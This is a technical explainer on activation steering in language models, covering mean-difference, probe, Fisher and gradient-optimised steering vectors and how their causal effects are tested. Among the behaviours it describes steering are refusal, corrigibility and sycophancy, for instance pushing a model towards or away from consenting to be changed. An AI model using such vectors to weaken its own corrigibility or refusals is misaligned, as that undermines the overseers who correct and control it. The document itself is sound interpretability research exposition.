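# Steering vectors from mean activation differences and from direct optimisation: how they are found and how their causal effects are tested

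## What a steering vector is and what it can be evidence for

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal activations while the model runs, to change what it writes. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, don't change. Researchers have used this technique, called activation steering or activation engineering, to make chat models more or less flattering, more or less likely to refuse requests, gloomier, or more formal.

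People use steering vectors to alter a model's behaviour with little compute and no retraining, and to learn what the model represents internally. If adding a vector makes a model more honest, that change alone is only weak evidence that the model has an internal representation of honesty and that the vector corresponds to it. Establishing those claims takes further experiments.

### The steering operation

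A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Most current language models use the transformer architecture, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each transformer layer reads from the tokens' lists, computes an output for each token and adds it to that token's list. This running list is called the residual stream, and at any depth it equals the token's original numbers plus the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the exponentials gives the probabilities of the next token.

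An activation is what the residual stream holds at one layer for one token. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that turns up often in this literature, there are 32 layers and each activation is 4,096 numbers long. If h is an activation and v is a steering vector of the same length, steering replaces h with

h′ = h + αv

where α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes towards the behaviour, a negative α pushes away from it, and α = 0 leaves the model alone. Usually the addition happens at one chosen layer, at some or all token positions. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the added term reaches every later layer unless one of them cancels it.

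Switching a model's output language is a harmless example of steering. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) recorded the activations of Qwen 3.5-2B, a small open model, on 20,000 pairs of English and Chinese sentences and found the direction at each layer that best separated the two languages. At α = 1, steering moves an activation along that direction by the average gap between the languages. Given an English sentence about a professor of medicine in Halifax, the unsteered model replied in English that the name was wrong. With the vector added at layer 17 and α = 3, it replied in Chinese that the sentence contained a factual error. Across the test prompts, this setting raised the share of Chinese characters in the output from zero to 95%.

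The score can be misleading even in this simple case. Steering at the model's last layer also raised the share of Chinese characters to nearly 100%, but the resulting text tended to collapse into repetition.

### Measuring vectors and their effects

The length, or norm, of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so (3, 4) has length 5. Length matters because a long enough vector will disturb any model. How long is enough depends on the model and the layer, because activations differ in size. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) therefore reports the length of αv divided by the average length of an unsteered activation at the same layer.

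Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match. It is their dot product, the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a cosine of 0. In thousands of dimensions, unlike in the plane, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured the cosines between one steering vector and 320 random directions in a 14-billion-parameter model and found a standard deviation of 0.014.

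We can also use the dot product to remove a direction from an activation, which is called ablation. If d has length 1 and μ is the average activation, then (h − μ)·d is how far h lies from the average along d, and subtracting that multiple of d from h removes this component. Ablation tests the effect of removing a direction, while steering tests the effect of adding more of it.

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions p and q, it is the sum of p·log(p/q) over all outcomes. It is 0 when the two are identical and grows as they become more different. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.51 between a fair coin and one that lands heads nine times in ten. Luo and colleagues use it to compare next-token probabilities with and without steering on neutral prompts unrelated to the target behaviour. This off-target KL measures how much a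 vector disturbs the model in general, and it can differ a lot between two vectors of equal length.

Held-out data are examples that played no part in building or tuning the vector. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, Raj used 900 examples to build the vector, another 300 to choose the layer, and a final 300 to test the result after every choice was fixed. Without such a split, if a researcher tries every layer and many strengths and reports the best result, that result is partly due to luck.

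### Concepts as directions, a hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the usual explanation for why adding one fixed vector can have a sensible effect. It holds that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activation space. The classic illustration comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as though a single direction represented gender regardless of the starting word.

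*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) finds that the evidence for the hypothesis is less consistent than its popularity suggests. The strong version, that models represent all their features as directions, has known counterexamples, such as language models that represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak version says only that some features are directions. Many cases support it, but it is nearly impossible to refute, because a counterexample shows only that one particular feature is not a direction. Even the evidence from word analogies depends on the test set. One well-known set of word vectors scored 75% on one collection of analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

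Their remedy is to make each claim about a single feature in a named model, layer and dataset. They also distinguish whether a simple linear readout can recover the feature from the activations and whether later computation uses it. Researchers tend to conflate these questions, but a feature can be easy to recover and still play no part in the output.

Adding a vector can steer a model even if the model does not represent the concept as that direction. Later layers only need to respond to the vector in a way that changes the score. Successful steering is therefore weaker evidence of such a representation than it looks.

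### Four claims

Suppose that a vector labelled "honesty" raises a model's honesty score. Someone reporting this might mean any of four things:

- Efficacy: adding the vector changes the output as intended.
- Specificity: comparable vectors, such as random ones of equal length, do not have the same effect.
- Target: the behaviour that changed is the one on the label, and not a proxy that moves the same score.
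- Use: the model's own computation runs through this direction when nobody is steering.

Efficacy is the easiest to establish because it only requires comparing steered and unsteered outputs on held-out examples. Showing efficacy doesn't establish any of the others, because many causes can produce the same change in a score. According to Luo and colleagues, the vector may carry the intended concept, but it may also disrupt the model broadly, reflect an accident of how the researcher built it, or make the model more likely to contradict the user.

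In the language example, the vector passes a check on specificity. At layer 18 with α = 5, it produced 99.4% Chinese characters, while random vectors of the same length produced 2.7%. A vector can also have the intended effect and fail this check. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B to change verbs from the present tense to the past. They measured each effect as a fraction of the effect of replacing the model's activations at every later layer with those from a prompt that properly demonstrates the task. The past-tense vector achieved 0.54 of this reference effect, but a vector built for a different task and scaled to the same length achieved 0.67. A random direction achieved only 0.18, so a comparison with random vectors alone would have wrongly suggested that the effect was specific to the past-tense vector.

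A steering vector can have a larger effect than random vectors without controlling the concept it was built to represent. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) built vectors from multiple-choice questions about social norms in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters. If a vector represented the judgment "expected", its effect should have moved to whichever letter now had that meaning, but it mostly stayed with the old letter. The paper measured how much steering raised the log-probability of the target answer relative to its opposite, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of equal length. This gain was 4.63 under the original lettering. After one of the reassignments, it was still 3.00 for the old letters but −0.33 for the intended meaning. A test that used only the original letters would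 therefore have looked like a clear success at steering moral judgment. On another dataset of social judgments, the effect followed the meaning more than the letter.

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, built one vector for Kantian ethics and one for utilitarianism, and each changed the scores for both frameworks by about the same amount. The overlap between the two vectors was mainly a general request to apply some ethical framework. Showing that each vector had a larger effect than a random one could not have revealed this problem, because a random vector contains no such request.

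Use is the hardest of the four to show, partly for a mathematical reason. For a small edit, the steered logits are approximately the old logits plus αJv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. If some nonzero vector u satisfies Ju = 0, then v and v + u have approximately the same effect on the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, conclude that infinitely many different directions can produce the same behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot show which of them the model relies on. The argument does not cover large edits, and it requires that such a u exists, which Venkatesh and Kurapath infer from work on models with more parameters than they strictly need. Even if J only shrinks many directions to almost nothing, an experimenter with a finite number of prompts will not be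 able to tell the candidates apart.

In Llama 3.1 8B, Shih and colleagues tested a vector that turns English words into Spanish. It achieved 0.82 of the reference effect, while none of four other directions of equal length exceeded 0.09. But the vector was 26 times as long as the typical change in the model's activation at that layer when correct translation examples replace scrambled ones in the prompt. When the vector was scaled down to the length of that change, its effect fell to 0.02. So the vector steers the model selectively without recreating the activation that the model itself produces. The test covered only one layer and one token position, so the model may keep the relevant information elsewhere.

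Researchers disagree about how much evidence is needed to show that a model uses a feature. Lee and colleagues count a feature that a linear readout can recover as causally used if editing its representation produces the matching change in output. Shih and colleagues also require later steps to compute correctly with the edited value, so that the same edit has different and predictable effects when the next step differs. The stricter standard is better for claims about how a model works, because an added vector can produce the right answer through a computation that the unsteered model never performs.

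Ablation tests more directly whether the unsteered model uses a direction, though the results can be hard to interpret. When Srivastav removed the language direction at the last layer of Qwen 3.5-2B while it was answering in Chinese, the share of Chinese characters fell from 89% to 18%. Removing it at early and middle layers changed nothing, even though adding the vector at middle layers could switch Chinese answers to English. Perhaps the model also represents the language in other directions at those layers, or later layers restore what the ablation removed. Either way, adding a direction at a layer can change the output even if the output doesn't normally depend on that direction there.

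### Two ways to find a vector

Researchers can compute a steering vector from examples or optimise it for a chosen outcome. In the first method, the researcher runs the model on contrast pairs, which are inputs that differ in the target behaviour and as little else as possible, and averages the differences between their activations. In the second, the researcher picks an objective, such as the probability of a particular text, and uses gradient descent to adjust the vector step by step to improve that objective, while the model's weights stay frozen.

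Researchers used optimisation to find steering vectors before they used mean activation differences. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (Subramani, Suresh and Peters, 2022) introduced latent steering vectors by optimising one vector per sentence until GPT-2 reproduced that sentence. Mean activation differences became common in 2023, when several groups used them, including Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*.

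The two methods leave different gaps in the evidence. A mean difference comes from activations the model actually produces, but it captures everything that differs systematically between the two sets of examples, including answer letters. An optimised vector isn't computed from such a contrast, but gradient descent selected it for efficacy. Its success on the training objective was therefore almost certain, and it can achieve that success through any mechanism the model allows.

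## Computing a direction from mean activation differences

Computing a steering vector from examples takes little more than subtraction and averaging:

1. Write contrast pairs, each with a positive and a negative text.
2. Choose a layer and a token at which to read the activations.
3. Run the model on both texts of every pair and record the activations there.
4. In each pair, subtract the negative activation from the positive one.
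5. Average the differences.
6. Rescale the result to a standard length, if vectors for several behaviours need to be comparable.

The method uses only forward passes, so it needs no gradients. Panickssery and colleagues took about five minutes on a single GPU to compute each vector.

### From one pair of prompts to hundreds

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced the earliest version, Activation Addition, which uses a single pair of short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and so involves no averaging. The method pads the shorter prompt with spaces so that the tokens line up, runs both prompts, and subtracts the activations at one layer, token by token. This gives a short sequence of vectors, one for each token position. The method then multiplies these vectors by a strength and adds them to the activations at the first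 tokens of the user's prompt. With the "Love" minus "Hate" difference added, a model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Adding a "weddings" vector at the best layer raised the share of GPT-2-XL's completions that mention weddings from about 2% to over 90%.

The choice of negative prompt can matter a lot. The vector for "Love" minus a blank prompt failed, and the model kept insulting the user. The activation for "Love" also contains unrelated information, such as that the text has just begun, and subtraction removes only what the two prompts share. "Hate" presumably shares more with "Love" than a blank does. However, the successful "weddings" vector used a blank, so a similar negative prompt is not always necessary.

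Turner and colleagues took the "Anger" minus "Calm" difference from the start of the network, where it reflects only the words themselves, and added it at layer 20. It had almost no effect, while the difference read at layer 20 made the output angry. Most of the vector's effect therefore comes from the computation in the layers between, so steering with it is not the same as adding an extra word to the prompt.

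With only one pair, the vector includes every accidental difference between the two prompts, with no averaging to reduce it. Turner and colleagues tried various pairs to find ones that worked. Panickssery and colleagues objected that the technique was unreliable across behaviours and prompts. Their method, Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), averages the activation differences across 290 to 1,000 pairs per behaviour.

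A CAA pair is one multiple-choice question written out twice, with a different answer letter at the end. For corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, one question asks whether the model consents to being changed so that it uses more slang. Option A is yes and option B is no. The positive copy ends in A and the negative copy in B, and everything before the letter is identical. If a(q, x) is the activation at the answer letter x after question q, the vector is

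v = (1/N) Σ [a(qᵢ, positive letter) − a(qᵢ, negative letter)]

The answer letter, such as B, is a reasonable place to look for sycophancy because the model has read both options by that point and the letter commits it to one of them. When Panickssery and colleagues let Llama 2 7B Chat continue after each letter, it typically justified the answer it had apparently just given. They also plotted the activations in two dimensions and found that they always separated by letter, but separated by behaviour as well only from about a third of the way through the layers. For refusal, the separation by behaviour appeared abruptly at layer 10.

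The resulting vectors worked for most behaviours. In Llama 2 13B Chat, the average probability of the corrigible answer on 50 held-out questions was 0.45 with the vector subtracted, 0.57 with no steering and 0.83 with the vector added. For sycophancy, the corresponding probabilities were 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, so adding the vector did not raise the probability of a sycophantic answer.

### Where to read and how to rescale

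CAA takes activations at the answer letter, but other positions are common. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses about 50 pairs per behaviour and takes activations at the last token of the prompt, before any answer. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) took activations at the full stop ending each true or false statement. They had first swapped activations between true and false versions of a prompt, and found that those over the end of the statement strongly affected whether the model called it true. When they used the last word instead, the activations sometimes varied mainly with the word itself, so that statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

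The token position at which activations are read can change how well the vector steers. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compared vectors averaged over the tokens of an answer with directions read at what it calls the execution boundary. When the researchers removed the execution-boundary direction from the answer-based vectors, steering weakened in every case. Averaging over answer tokens therefore seems to mix a component that helps produce the behaviour with others that only reflect text already written. Prompt format also matters, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares how vectors converge under seven formats.

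Rescaling changes a vector's length but not its direction. Raw vectors for different behaviours have different lengths, so a strength of 1 would change the activations more for some behaviours than for others. At a given layer, Raj rescales the vectors for all seven behaviours to their average length, while *Forecasting Side Effects* rescales each vector to length 1.

### What the mean difference minimises

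One reason to average the differences between pairs is that the mean difference is the constant shift from negative activations to positive ones with the least squared error. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) states this as a theorem, and the proof is short.

Write h₊ and h₋ for the two activations in a pair, d = h₊ − h₋ for their difference, and m for the mean of d over all pairs. We want the v that minimises

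L(v) = average of |h₊ − (h₋ + v)|² = average of |d − v|²

Split d − v into (d − m) + (m − v) and expand the square:

L(v) = average of |d − m|² + 2(m − v)·(average of d − m) + |m − v|²

The first term does not depend on v, and the middle term is zero because deviations from a mean average to zero. The last term is zero when v = m and positive otherwise, so the minimum is at the mean difference.

Suppose three pairs of two-dimensional activations have differences (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 3). Their mean is (2, 1), which equals the first difference and is a distance of 2 from each of the others, so its average squared error is (0 + 4 + 4)/3, or 8/3. Using any other vector raises this error by the square of that vector's distance from the mean. For example, (2, 0) is a distance of 1 from the mean, so its error is 8/3 + 1.

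The mean of the differences equals the difference of the means, so shuffling which activations are paired would not change the vector. Pairing helps only because it ensures that both sets contain the same questions. Pairs with longer differences have more influence on the mean, as *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out. If we scaled each of the three differences to length 1 before averaging, the third would have less influence and the result would point along roughly (2, 0.7) instead of (2, 1).

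The theorem does not guarantee that the optimal vector steers the model's output well, because L(v) does not measure that output. L(v) weights errors in all coordinates equally, while later layers may respond to some coordinates and ignore others. If they respond only to the second coordinate in the example, the pairs need shifts of 1, −1 and 3, and the optimal vector, (2, 1), pushes the second pair the wrong way. If they respond only to the first, (2, 0) steers exactly as well as (2, 1) despite its larger error.

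The objective also covers only shifts from negative examples, whereas in practice a steering vector is usually added to every input. Im and Li found that, on questions Llama 2 7B Chat already answered in the desired way, adding the mean difference lowered the probability of the desired answer for all seven behaviours they tested, by 7 to 53 percentage points. The vector still raised the overall scores because of large improvements on the other questions.

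### Principal components

The first principal component of a set of vectors is the direction along which they vary most. *Forecasting Side Effects* notes that methods using this direction are sometimes loosely called "difference of means". For example, Zou and colleagues, in their 2023 work on representation engineering, took the first principal component of the paired differences.

The result depends heavily on whether the mean is subtracted first, as in standard principal component analysis (PCA). In the three-pair example, subtracting it leaves (0, 0), (0, −2) and (0, 2), whose first component is (0, 1). This is the direction in which the differences vary from pair to pair, and its cosine with the mean difference is only 0.45. The subtraction has removed the 2 that all three differences share in their first coordinate. In the ideal case where every pair differs by exactly the same vector,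 the subtraction leaves only zeros and, as Im and Li observe, the first component is undefined.

*EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, offers both this version and one that avoids the problem. The second version subtracts each pair's midpoint from both of its activations, which leaves +d/2 and −d/2. These average to zero, so PCA's mean subtraction changes nothing and the shared part remains. For the same three pairs, the result is about (1, 0.92), with a cosine of 0.96 to the mean difference. The sign is arbitrary in both versions because v and −v lie along the same line, so *EasySteer* flips the vector if positive examples score lower along it than negative ones.

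### Classifiers and the Fisher direction

Another option is to train a linear classifier, or probe, to tell positive activations from negative ones, and to use its weights w as the steering vector. The classifier is usually logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum w·h of the entries of an activation h and converts it into a probability that the example is positive. Im and Li show that if training starts from w = 0, the first step of gradient descent moves w in exactly the direction of the mean difference. Later steps depend more on examples that the classifier still gets wrong, so the final direction can differ from the mean difference.

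The two directions are closer when the classes are better separated. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports the cosine similarity between them in a Llama and a Qwen model. For compassion, it was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where the honest and dishonest activations overlapped more.

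The Fisher direction, from a statistical method of 1936, makes the difference explicit. It is

w = S⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the class means and S is the within-class covariance, which describes how much examples of the same class vary in each direction. Multiplying by S⁻¹ in effect divides by that spread. If the spread is equal in all directions, the Fisher direction is the mean difference. Marks and Tegmark prove that with unlimited data and equal covariance in both classes, logistic regression finds the Fisher direction.

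Take the mean difference (2, 1) again, and suppose that within each class the first coordinate has variance 1, the second has variance 4, and the two are uncorrelated. The Fisher direction is then (2/1, 1/4), or (2, 0.25). Giving the second coordinate less weight helps a classifier because that coordinate is a noisy clue to the class. But moving the average negative activation to the average positive one still requires adding the full (2, 1). Marks and Tegmark describe the same conflict for a truth direction. If another feature varies among the statements and its direction is not perpendicular to the truth direction, the classifier's direction tilts away from the truth direction, which reduces interference from that feature.

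The tilt can become extreme when there are fewer examples than dimensions. With 900 pairs and 4,096-dimensional activations, the deviations from the two class means span at most 1,798 dimensions, so the sample shows no within-class variation in at least 2,298 dimensions. S then has no inverse, and the usual remedy, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) also describes, is to add a multiple λ of the identity matrix to S. A large λ brings the result back to the mean difference. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) shows that with a small λ, the result approaches the part of the mean difference that lies entirely in the dimensions without within-class variation. That part may separate the sample perfectly even if it is a small fraction of what distinguishes the classes.

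*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) makes a related argument about probes fitted by ordinary least squares to predict a number, such as a year. Along each principal component of the activations, the probe's weight is the covariance with the target divided by the variance of the activations. A component with covariance 1 and variance 4 gets a weight of 0.25, while one with covariance 0.01 and variance 0.001 gets a weight of 10. The probe can therefore depend mostly on directions in which the model's activations vary little, and the paper argues that such directions fail when a researcher tests them by intervention.

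### When responses cancel in the mean

The mean difference misses any direction along which the pairs' differences cancel. In the three-pair example, the three differences have dot products of 0, 4 and −4 with the direction (1, −2). Two of the pairs differ a great deal along this direction, but the dot products sum to zero, so the mean difference is perpendicular to it.

In *Who Moved My Z Boson?*, Urquía-Calderón, Kato and colleagues (2026) encountered a version of this problem in a network that generates particle collisions, where they could measure side effects exactly. They wanted to shift the mass of the Z boson, which appears as a peak in the combined mass of muon pairs, without disturbing muon pairs of other masses. Vectors built from activations, by a mean difference or a linear probe, changed the output in ways they could not interpret physically. They then computed the gradient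 of each muon pair's log mass with respect to the activations, because the dot product of this gradient with a small steering vector predicts how far that pair's mass will move.

They then compared three ways to combine the gradients, each scaled to length 1:

- The difference between the average gradient of Z pairs and that of other pairs. This constrains only the average response of the other pairs, so individual responses can be large if they cancel.
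- The Fisher direction. This limits how much the responses of the other pairs vary, but all of them can still shift together.
- The Fukunaga–Koontz criterion, which makes the average squared response of Z pairs as large as possible relative to that of all classes together. Squares can't cancel.

They chose strengths that moved the Z peak by similar amounts and counted the muon pairs in each mass bin below 60 GeV, well away from the Z at about 91 GeV. The counts changed by 36% on average with the difference of means, 72% with the Fisher direction and 11% with Fukunaga–Koontz.

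These vectors are averages of an output's gradients rather than of activations, so the percentages don't apply to CAA. The same kind of cancellation does affect CAA, because opposing components cancel in any mean.

### Which direction has the larger effect

*The Geometry of Truth* was an early paper to compare the causal effects of mean-difference and classifier directions. Marks and Tegmark computed both from simple statements, such as which country a city is in, and tested them on statements about the meanings of Spanish words, which the model had to label TRUE or FALSE. They added each vector to the activations of false statements, or subtracted it from those of true ones, and measured how much the model's labelling changed. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it did true ones, or the reverse.

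| Statements used to compute the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Classifier | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, with negations | Classifier | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, with negations | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
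| "Larger than" | Classifier | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | Mean difference | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Classifier | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Mean difference | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Probable and improbable text | Classifier | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Probable and improbable text | Mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

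In LLaMA-2-13B, the truth directions from the two methods classified the test statements about equally well, but the mean difference had the larger effect every time, often by a wide margin. A direction's accuracy in detecting a feature is therefore a poor guide to how strongly it steers the model. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the gap in effect was much smaller, and the classifier's direction sometimes steered more strongly.

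Part of the gap may come from the vectors' lengths. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement would give the same score, on that vector's own probe, as the average true statement. This makes the mean-difference vector as long as the distance between the class means, and a classifier's vector as long as that distance multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The classifier's vector was therefore never longer than the mean difference, and its push was weaker when the angle was larger.

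The last two rows of the table raise a different doubt, about whether the test can separate truth from plausibility. These directions come from non-factual text that ends in either a likely or an unlikely word, so they should capture plausibility rather than truth. In the smaller model, however, the mean difference from this text scored 0.70 at making the model treat false statements as true, close to the 0.77 from statements about cities. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 among the Spanish test statements, so the test could hardly distinguish them.

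Later comparisons disagree about PCA. Im and Li steered Llama 2 7B Chat at the same layer with the mean difference, a vector from a classifier, and PCA of the differences. On multiple-choice questions, the mean difference gave the highest probability of the desired answer for all seven behaviours. For corrigibility, the probability was 86% with the mean difference, 79% with the classifier and 64% with PCA. In free-form answers, which GPT-4 scored, the classifier had the largest effect on three of the seven behaviours. PCA may have done worse partly because its vectors were too short. Im and Li gave them length 1 and tried multipliers only up to 3, while the mean difference kept its natural length. In the main comparison of *Where Steering Signals Come From*, PCA of the differences was strongest. The mean difference is a sensible default, but I would not call it the best direction in general.

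### What else differs between the two sets

Averaging over many pairs shrinks the differences that vary at random between pairs but keeps the systematic ones. Suppose each pair's difference is t + cn + e, where t is the effect of the target behaviour, n is the direction of some unwanted feature, c is how much more of that feature the positive text has than the negative text, and e is noise. The mean is then t, plus n times the average of c, plus a noise term that shrinks with more pairs. Adding pairs therefore doesn't remove n unless c averages to zero.

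For answer letters, let n be the difference between ending in A and ending in B, so c is 1 when the positive answer is A and −1 when it is B. If the positive answer is A in a fraction p of the pairs, the average of c is 2p − 1. This average is 0 when the letters are balanced, 0.6 when p is 0.8, and 1 when the positive answer is always A. Gao and colleagues computed their vectors from questions in which each letter always had the same meaning, and the vectors' effects mostly stayed with the old letters.

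If the polite answers in a dataset are usually longer than the rude ones, a politeness vector will also include whatever the model represents about length. To avoid this, a researcher can match the lengths within each pair or make the polite answer longer in only half of the pairs.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) measured how much an imbalance of topics in the data harms mean-based steering vectors. It used ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, and computed vectors from two datasets of equal size. One dataset had the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from a single group of topics. The skewed data lowered the steering score from 0.565 to 0.306, and the resulting vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction. Removing the component along that direction raised the score to 0.583, but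 this requires topic labels. The paper's own method, which estimates the unwanted variation from concept labels alone, reached 0.543.

Sometimes the unwanted feature comes from the model's own pattern of mistakes. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) considers vectors that contrast a model's successes with its failures at judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. If nearly all the failures are contradictions, the vector roughly captures the difference between the two labels, and it pushes the model towards one label instead of better reasoning. Balancing successes and failures within each label would cancel this effect, but switching to PCA did not help.

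Even correct labels do not determine the direction. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* computed two vectors, each from a different set of 80 question pairs, by subtracting the mean activation for wrong answers from the mean for correct answers. The model gave more probability to the correct answers in one set and to the wrong answers in the other. The two vectors pointed in opposing directions when projected into two dimensions.

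Marks and Tegmark tried to cancel the confound between a statement's truth and its probability by combining datasets in which the two have correlations of opposite signs. In their statements about cities, true sentences tend to be more probable, with a correlation of 0.85. In the negated versions the correlation is −0.63, because a model assigns "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in". Combining the two sets raised the mean difference's effect in the 13-billion-parameter model from 0.77 to 0.85 for false statements. But when they combined "larger than" with "smaller than" statements, the effect fell from 0.71 to 0.26, and they could not explain why.

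## Optimising a direction to produce chosen text or preferences

Direct optimisation searches for a vector that produces a desired output, whereas a mean difference is computed without regard to what the model goes on to write. The researcher chooses a loss, a number that falls as the output gets closer to the desired one, and adjusts the vector to lower it.

### The algorithm

1. Freeze the model's weights, so that only the vector v can change.
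2. Choose a layer, and start v at zero or at small random numbers.
3. Run the model on a few training examples, adding v to the activations at that layer.
4. Compute the loss from the model's output probabilities.
5. Work backwards through the later layers to find the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each entry of v. This step is backpropagation.
6. Move v a small step against the gradient, and shorten it if it has grown too long.
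7. Repeat from step 3. Check v on validation examples at intervals, and keep the version that does best on them.

*How to get the best and fairest performance out of your ASR* (2026) applies this routine to speech recognition. The researchers started with a zero vector for each layer and trained the vectors together for 500 steps. They tested them on validation recordings every 33 steps and kept the set with the lowest character error rate. The learning rate had to suit the model, so they used 0.05 for HuBERT, which has large activations, and 0.001 for wav2vec 2.0.

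A small example shows why an optimised vector can differ from a mean difference. Adding a short vector v changes an output score by about g·v, where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the activation. The mean difference in the earlier three-pair example was (2, 1). If g = (0.2, 1), the later layers respond five times as strongly to the second coordinate as to the first, and adding the mean difference raises the score by about 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 1 = 1.4.

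For a fixed length, g·v is largest when v points along g. The vector along g with the same length as (2, 1) is about (0.44, 2.19), and it raises the score by 2.28. Both vectors raise the score, but the cosine between them is only 0.61, and the optimised one has only a small component along the coordinate in which the two sets of activations differ most.

In this approximation, doubling v doubles the gain, so there is no best length and researchers have to limit it some other way. *PIVOT* (Fawzi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty proportional to the squared length. In the example, maximising g·v − λ|v|² gives v = g/(2λ), which is (0.4, 2) when λ = 0.25. In a trial on its Gemini models, Google DeepMind rescaled its vectors for evaluation to about 5% of the average activation's length.

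### Raising the probability of a target text

The most direct objective is the probability of one particular text. For a sentence with tokens x₁ to x_T, Subramani and colleagues looked for the v that maximises

Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; v)

Each term is the log-probability of the next token given the correct tokens before it, so the sum is the log-probability of the whole sentence. The experiments used the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers, and sentences from film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia. Once a vector had been optimised for a sentence, the model was given that vector and a start-of-text marker, and it chose the most probable token at every step.

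Subramani and colleagues scored the output with BLEU-4, which measures overlap with the target in runs of up to four words and gives an exact match 100. Adding the vector at every token after the attention step of layer 6 gave a score of 100, and adding it there at the first token alone gave 99.8. Adding it to the token embeddings, before the first layer, gave 34, and adding it just before the model computes its logits gave 6.7. Little computation remains at that last point, so the vector can hardly do more than favour the same tokens at every step, whereas a sentence needs different tokens at different steps.

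Subramani and colleagues took their success as a sign that the model already contained the information needed to produce these sentences. But a vector of 768 numbers is also large enough to store a sentence itself. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so identifying one takes about 16 bits and a 128-token sentence takes about 2,000 bits. Even at 16 bits per number, the vector holds over 12,000. The researchers did find that the vectors draw on the model and don't simply memorise the text. Still, GPT-2 is unlikely to have a meaningful direction for each sentence in a news archive, and different random starts gave different vectors for the same sentence.

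Subramani and colleagues also optimised vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative review sentences, averaged each group, and subtracted the negative average from the positive one. Adding 1.5 times this difference to the vector for "the desserts were very bland" changed "bland" to "tasty". Subtracting 1.5 times the difference from the vector for "the taste is excellent!" produced repetitive text about bitter taste, while subtracting twice the difference produced "the taste is unpleasant."

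To steer towards a concept, a researcher can train one vector on many responses that express it. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses 72 training examples for each concept. In one example, for a concept about biochemical compounds, the instruction is a question about what a fixed asset is in finance, and the response compares such assets to proteins and enzymes. Training maximises the same sum of log-probabilities, now taken over the response given the instruction. This raises the probability of the whole response, including the parts that any competent answer about fixed assets would contain.

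### BiPO: comparing two responses

A preference objective compares two responses to the same question, so much of what they have in common cancels out. The best-known version for steering vectors is bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), which Cao, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024).

Cao and colleagues criticised CAA, which reads activations at an answer letter. Panickssery and colleagues had found that Llama 2 typically went on to justify the letter, but Cao and colleagues found that it often did not when the letter stood for something unethical. One question asks whether to keep a discovery of buried gold secret. After the letter for keeping it secret, and with CAA's wealth-seeking vector added, the model still recommended acting with integrity. The activation at the letter may therefore not lead to the behaviour.

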